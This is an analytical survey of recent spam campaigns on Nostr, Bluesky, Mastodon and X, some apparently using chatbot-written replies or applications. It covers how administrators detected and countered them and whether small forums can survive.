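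## Reports of particular spam campaigns

Administrators and users often describe a spam campaign in public while they are still fighting it. Their posts can show how the spammer got past a filter and what the spammer tried next, details that large datasets rarely show. The posts are less reliable on whether a language model was involved, because people can seldom tell from a short, fluent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

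### "ReplyGuy" on Nostr, 2024

In September 2024, Nostr users were getting automated replies to almost everything they posted, many from accounts with "ReplyGuy" in their names. The replies appeared in users' notifications, so people could notice them without special tools.

Users first muted a string of characters that the replies had in common, and the spammer removed it. Muting the accounts failed too, because new keys are free. Many people then stopped reading from free public relays and switched to paid or web-of-trust relays. The switch protected them, but it isn't clear whether it ended the campaign or the operator lost interest. A user called Moss wrote in March 2025 that the spam had interrupted Nostr's growth and driven many people away for a time, but gave no figures.

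Moss described a newer group of spam accounts that posted "GM" greetings in the hope of tips. They had very few followers, but four accounts followed most of them, and at least one of those four was in the trust network that a popular relay used. Moss believed that the owner of that account was sabotaging the network. A careless user could have done the same damage, since a trust filter treats careless and malicious follows alike.

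Chatbots almost certainly wrote some of the replies from this period. When someone complained about ReplyGuy, an account called ReplyGirl responded with seven tips, including installing WordPress plugins and looking up the spammer's internet address in the comment history, neither of which is possible on Nostr. An account called dave recommended contacting the support team of "the Nostr platform", although no company runs Nostr. A third, Avery, couldn't open an image in the post it was answering because it didn't recognise the web domain. Only ReplyGirl's name connects any of these accounts to ReplyGuy, so the others may have had different owners. At least one hobbyist ran several reply bots on Nostr with Google's Gemini model and free tools. The bots collected a total of about 1,000 satoshis (roughly a dollar) a day before the hobbyist felt guilty and shut them down.

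Gleason (2024) thought ReplyGuy had exposed a contradiction in what Nostr's users wanted. They wanted anyone to be able to create an anonymous, disposable identity and be seen by everyone, but they didn't want spam from anonymous strangers. Gleason pointed out that a web-of-trust relay has to start from somebody's list of follows, so it still has an authority. Gleason preferred a trial period in which new keys could do only certain things, but suspected that people on Nostr would hate it. Such a trial period is a version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe for newcomers.

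### Polite disagreement on Bluesky, December 2024

Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* described accounts that replied to strangers' posts with courteous objections, apparently to provoke arguments. Recipients noticed the pattern because one account after another disagreed in the same respectful tone. Fediverse Report wrote that month that Bluesky's staff were hunting the bots and seemed to be succeeding, but it didn't say how the staff found them.

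The evidence for a language model is stronger here than in any of the other cases on open networks. One account posted part of its instructions, which asked for a clear and respectful disagreement in under 300 characters and included a sample reply to somebody who had wanted time to think about a pardon. Willison had no public copy to link to, and the account no longer existed, so readers cannot verify the leak. It also came from only one account, and the others could have used different software.

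The motive was harder to work out. The replies had no link and Bluesky didn't pay for popularity, so under the break-even condition this spam earned nothing. Willison quotes a theory from a user called rahaeli, who had watched the bots' behaviour change and concluded that a toolmaker was testing software to rent to other people. By February 2026 there was a market for such software on Twitter (now X), and Willison (2026) found that sellers call their products "reply guy tools". This makes the theory more plausible, though nothing connects those products to the 2024 accounts.

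ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots* reports that Lion Cassens, a doctoral candidate in the Netherlands, noticed odd replies under a German newspaper's Bluesky post. They led him to a group of accounts with similar profiles and AI-generated pictures that replied to three German newspapers. The messages were fairly harmless, and Cassens worried mainly about what the owner might use the accounts for later.

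### Tailored applications to Mastodon servers, July 2025

The blogger Aphyr helps run a Mastodon server for about 600 queer members of the leather scene. Applicants write a sentence or two about their connection to the scene, and in almost six years this requirement had kept out all but a handful of spammers. In July 2025, an applicant with the username "mrfr" wrote about consent, safety and particular kinks. The phrasing was slightly generic, but so were some genuine applications, and Aphyr approved the account. A few hours later it posted an advertisement for a market-research report on graphene batteries.

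Accounts with the same username had applied to other servers. The applicant to loud.computer, a server with seven users, praised weird and playful online creativity. The applicant to ni.hil.ist expressed a taste for irony and existential reflection, and its moderators rejected the application. Administrators discovered the campaign because they talked to each other and the spammer had carelessly used one username everywhere and linked every post to one company's website. Those mistakes also made the accounts easy to remove. Aphyr expected the spammer to correct them soon, if that hadn't already happened.

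Aphyr strongly suspects that a language model was used, for two reasons besides the style. First, a post on another server described a report about the interior-design market as if it gave decorating tips, a mistake that someone who had read the report would be unlikely to make. Second, paying someone to research each community would be expensive for such small, well-moderated servers. The second reason is weaker if the aim was to raise the company's position in search results, because the links could then have been worth something even if nobody on the server read them. Even so, a person would have had to study each server to place a few links that moderators would soon delete, and a model makes that work affordable.

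The ease of generating text mattered more in this case than in the others. The application form still keeps out people unwilling to fill it in, but it no longer deters spammers who can have a language model do it.

### Bulk registrations in August and September 2026

Szell (2026) reported that attempted sign-ups at datasci.social rose by more than 1,000%, to at least eleven times the earlier number. Szell gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from two a week to 22 or from 200 to 2,200. Szell also published nothing that would let others check whether AI bots were responsible, and didn't report that the attempts had stopped.

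A jump in registrations is poor evidence that spammers are using a language model. In May 2023, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that sign-ups on mastodon.social had gone from about three a minute to 900. The spammers registered from more than 1,500 internet addresses at 400 providers and sent private messages promoting fake cryptocurrency investments. They needed a script and many addresses, but not a language model, because they could send everyone much the same message.

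Administrators recognised the "Boom Protocol" accounts of September 2026 by their shared features and wrote rules to stop them. IFTAS reported on 11 September that the attacker had changed approach several times within days, quickly overcoming each defence. It asked administrators to use private groups and email instead of publishing details of what worked, since the attacker might be reading. One administrator had a fix that took two minutes to install but would share it only by direct message. None of the administrators whose posts IFTAS collected had found a lasting defence. They also offered no evidence that the attacker used a language model, and a programmer following the administrators' public discussions could have changed the script by hand.

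Administrators had much more success against an earlier attack of this sort. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) describes how they stopped almost all the spam within 48 hours in October 2024. Much of the work was finding unattended servers. When six remained, IFTAS added them to its Do Not Interact list, and servers that used its FediCheck tool blocked them automatically. Mastodon had also begun closing registration on unattended servers after an attack in February 2024, which IFTAS thinks probably helped. Blocking an abandoned server is effective because its owner isn't there to respond, but in 2026 the administrators faced someone who did respond.

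Because these groups were private, a volunteer who belonged to none of them had to find the right person to ask while the spam accounts were still arriving.

### Fake followers who never post

In autumn 2026, the Dutch group Post-X Society left an AT Protocol server open as a honeypot, a trap that looks like an easy target. In two months, 223 fake accounts registered, with usernames made of a first name, a few random letters and some digits. None of them posted, but each followed about 36 accounts, often the same ones, for a total of about 8,000 follows. Registrations rose from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November.

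The accounts that the fakes followed included impersonators of an American political commentator and a Texan senator, and a supposed expert who offered to help people who said they had been hacked. A few thousand followers make such an account more convincing. Post-X Society leaves open whether the owners of these accounts paid for the followers, since the fakes may have followed some accounts only to look normal.

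This fraud does not depend on cheap text, because the fake accounts post nothing. In the break-even condition, c_text is zero whoever runs the accounts, and nearly all the cost is in creating them and keeping them from being banned. The recovery scammer does have to write to victims, but could paste in the same two sentences each time. A detector of machine-written posts could not catch the fake accounts. A follower count includes all of them, but a trust score calculated from a reader's own position in the network would mostly exclude them.

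Bluesky had already banned 167 of the 223 accounts, or 75%. This is unusually good evidence of recall, the share of spam accounts that Bluesky catches, because Post-X Society collected the accounts independently of whether Bluesky would catch them. The true figure may be higher, since 53 new accounts a week were arriving in November and many of the 56 not yet banned could have been only days old. But the figure applies only to people who look for a badly guarded server, who may be easier to catch than those who register with Bluesky itself.

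Post-X Society's *Like-legers op BlueSky* (2026) describes a related network that sold or gave away likes. Someone created 113 accounts within 19 minutes on 6 July 2026. None of them posted, but all liked the same 61 posts. Many of these posts were about Wolvesville, a phone game that gives players a badge if a post about it gets enough likes. One player with a single follower had 357 likes. Musicians and streamers also received likes, so Post-X Society believes the network's owner was taking orders.

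The researchers found the network with a program that monitors Bluesky's public stream for accounts that act at the same moment, regardless of what they write. It then checks whether the accounts also registered together, liked the same posts or had many friends Bluesky had suspended. An account counts as highly suspicious only if it shows at least two such signs. Outsiders can run these checks because the AT Protocol makes likes and registration times public, whereas on X only the company could run them.

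### What X could do with control of the whole network

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected posts about the campaign by Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, as it went on. Bier said that most of the accounts had been posting slop about artificial intelligence to build an audience, so that AI companies would pay them for promotion. Outsiders can't check his claim because X didn't publish the accounts or its method, but X has better evidence than a Mastodon moderator judging one suspicious application. Some spammers were using Grok, the chatbot built into X, and the company said it had blocked them from using it this way.

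X's figure, which covers one type of abuse in one sweep, is about the number of accounts that Bluesky took down every week or so in 2025 for all kinds of offences.

X removed the accounts for everyone at once, which nobody can do on Mastodon or Nostr. It can also change what spam earns, because it pays popular authors. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company uses Grok to expel accounts from this payment scheme if they beg for engagement. X also controls the interface that other companies' software uses to post, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that this interface started to block automated spam replies in February.

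These measures did not stop one determined spammer, who Bier said had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about every four and a half days. Bier joked that X might as well hire such people because they knew its code so well. X now took 12 to 18 hours to block a new method, according to Bier, whereas Twitter had let the same problem run for months. If each method worked for 12 to 18 hours, this spammer was still getting through between a tenth and a sixth of the time.

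X also blocked people by mistake. One user who had received a spam notice asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. PiunikaWeb reported in May that other users complained that X had blocked them for automated activity, and that very active accounts seemed to be affected most. After the July removals, a user quoted in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) was pleased but thought millions of bots remained.

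By October, X was asking suspicious accounts to prove that a human was running them. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, explains that the owner can send a selfie video or use a phone's face or fingerprint reader. This liveness check is weaker than proof of personhood. It can show that somebody is present, but one person could pass it for 50 accounts unless X also compares faces. Hutchinson adds that reports suggest X's bot problem has got worse under Elon Musk, who had promised to defeat the bots.

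Unlike the volunteers who fought Boom Protocol, X's staff can share the details of a new defence without showing them to the spammer. Bier could safely post in public because he announced that X had blocked a method but didn't explain how.

### Campaigns that nobody noticed

Most of these campaigns were noticed because the spammer made a mistake. A bot posted its instructions, a spammer used one username on every server, and a like-seller registered 113 accounts in one morning. Spammers who avoided such mistakes would be missing from the reports, so we can't use the reports to estimate how many campaigns there are, what share involve language models, or how often a defence works. Even when a defence seems to have ended a campaign, the spammer may only have switched to something less obvious.

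The bias probably affects language models more than other tools. People suspected a model when the writing was generic or contained a misunderstanding, and these clues will become rarer as models improve. But people can also blame a model for a campaign that a simple script could have run. The first error undercounts campaigns that use models and the second overcounts them, and nobody knows which is larger.

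Checking a list of people chosen in advance gives a better idea of scale, because the result doesn't depend on which victims complained. ABC News reports that Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech checked the 100 most-followed named people on Bluesky in November 2024 and found that 44% had at least one duplicate account posing as them. Two weeks later, Bluesky had removed about two-thirds of the duplicates. A researcher could study machine-written replies in a similar way by opening ordinary accounts, posting about everyday subjects, and investigating everyone who replied.

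### Will small forums become untenable?

After the "mrfr" applications, Aphyr predicted that small forums like the leather server would become "untenable", perhaps within five or ten years. Aphyr argued that spammers can keep sending applications even if only a few succeed, and moderators have to read them all. Stricter screening would keep out more spammers but also turn away real people looking for a community that may be hard to find elsewhere. Interviews would take too long, and Aphyr thinks software may eventually fake those as well.

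*The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, a post on werd.io, agrees that language models make these attacks more sophisticated, but notes that forum spam was already an arms race in the days of classic forum software, when spammers also earned good money from links and kept looking for ways around each new barrier.

People who commented on Aphyr's post had more practical suggestions:

- Tim Bray doubted that any existing spam business could survive CoSocial's annual fee, and thought a much lower one would probably do.
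- Kevin Lyda was considering a server only for friends from real life.
- Linc wanted posts to be private by default, with a selection made public, so that spammers would have less to gain.
- Jeff Warner pointed to private file-sharing communities, where members vouch for newcomers, and advised forums to admit no more people than they can look after.
- Frederick remembered a forum with more than 100,000 members that cut spam drastically by refusing free email addresses.
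- indrora mentioned forums that keep newcomers in a separate area until moderators accept them, and hoped it wouldn't come to that.

Another reader suggested that moderators tell applicants to write in their own words, however awkwardly, and learn the signs of machine-written text. Aphyr replied that this campaign had fooled moderators who were already looking for such signs, and that several friends had recently seen real people banned on suspicion.

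The other suggestions might well work, but all of them make a forum harder for a stranger to join. Aphyr considered admitting only people who meet a moderator in person, but objected that this would exclude those who are closeted, isolated or living under repression. A fee could put off some of the same people if paying it means giving their name. Bray and Aphyr can therefore both be right, since Bray predicts the survival of a paid server and Aphyr the failure of one that admits strangers on the basis of two sentences.

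About 17 months have passed since the prediction. Bray's server was still running in October 2026. The attacks that administrators reported in 2026 were larger than the "mrfr" campaign but cruder, and none of the reports described here involves a forum that closed because of machine-written applications. This is weak evidence against Aphyr's prediction, because Aphyr expected later spammers to build believable personas over time, and moderators would be least likely to notice those accounts. Administrators could test the prediction by recording how many of the people they approve later turn out to be spammers. Aphyr's server approved a handful of spammers in the almost six years before July 2025.
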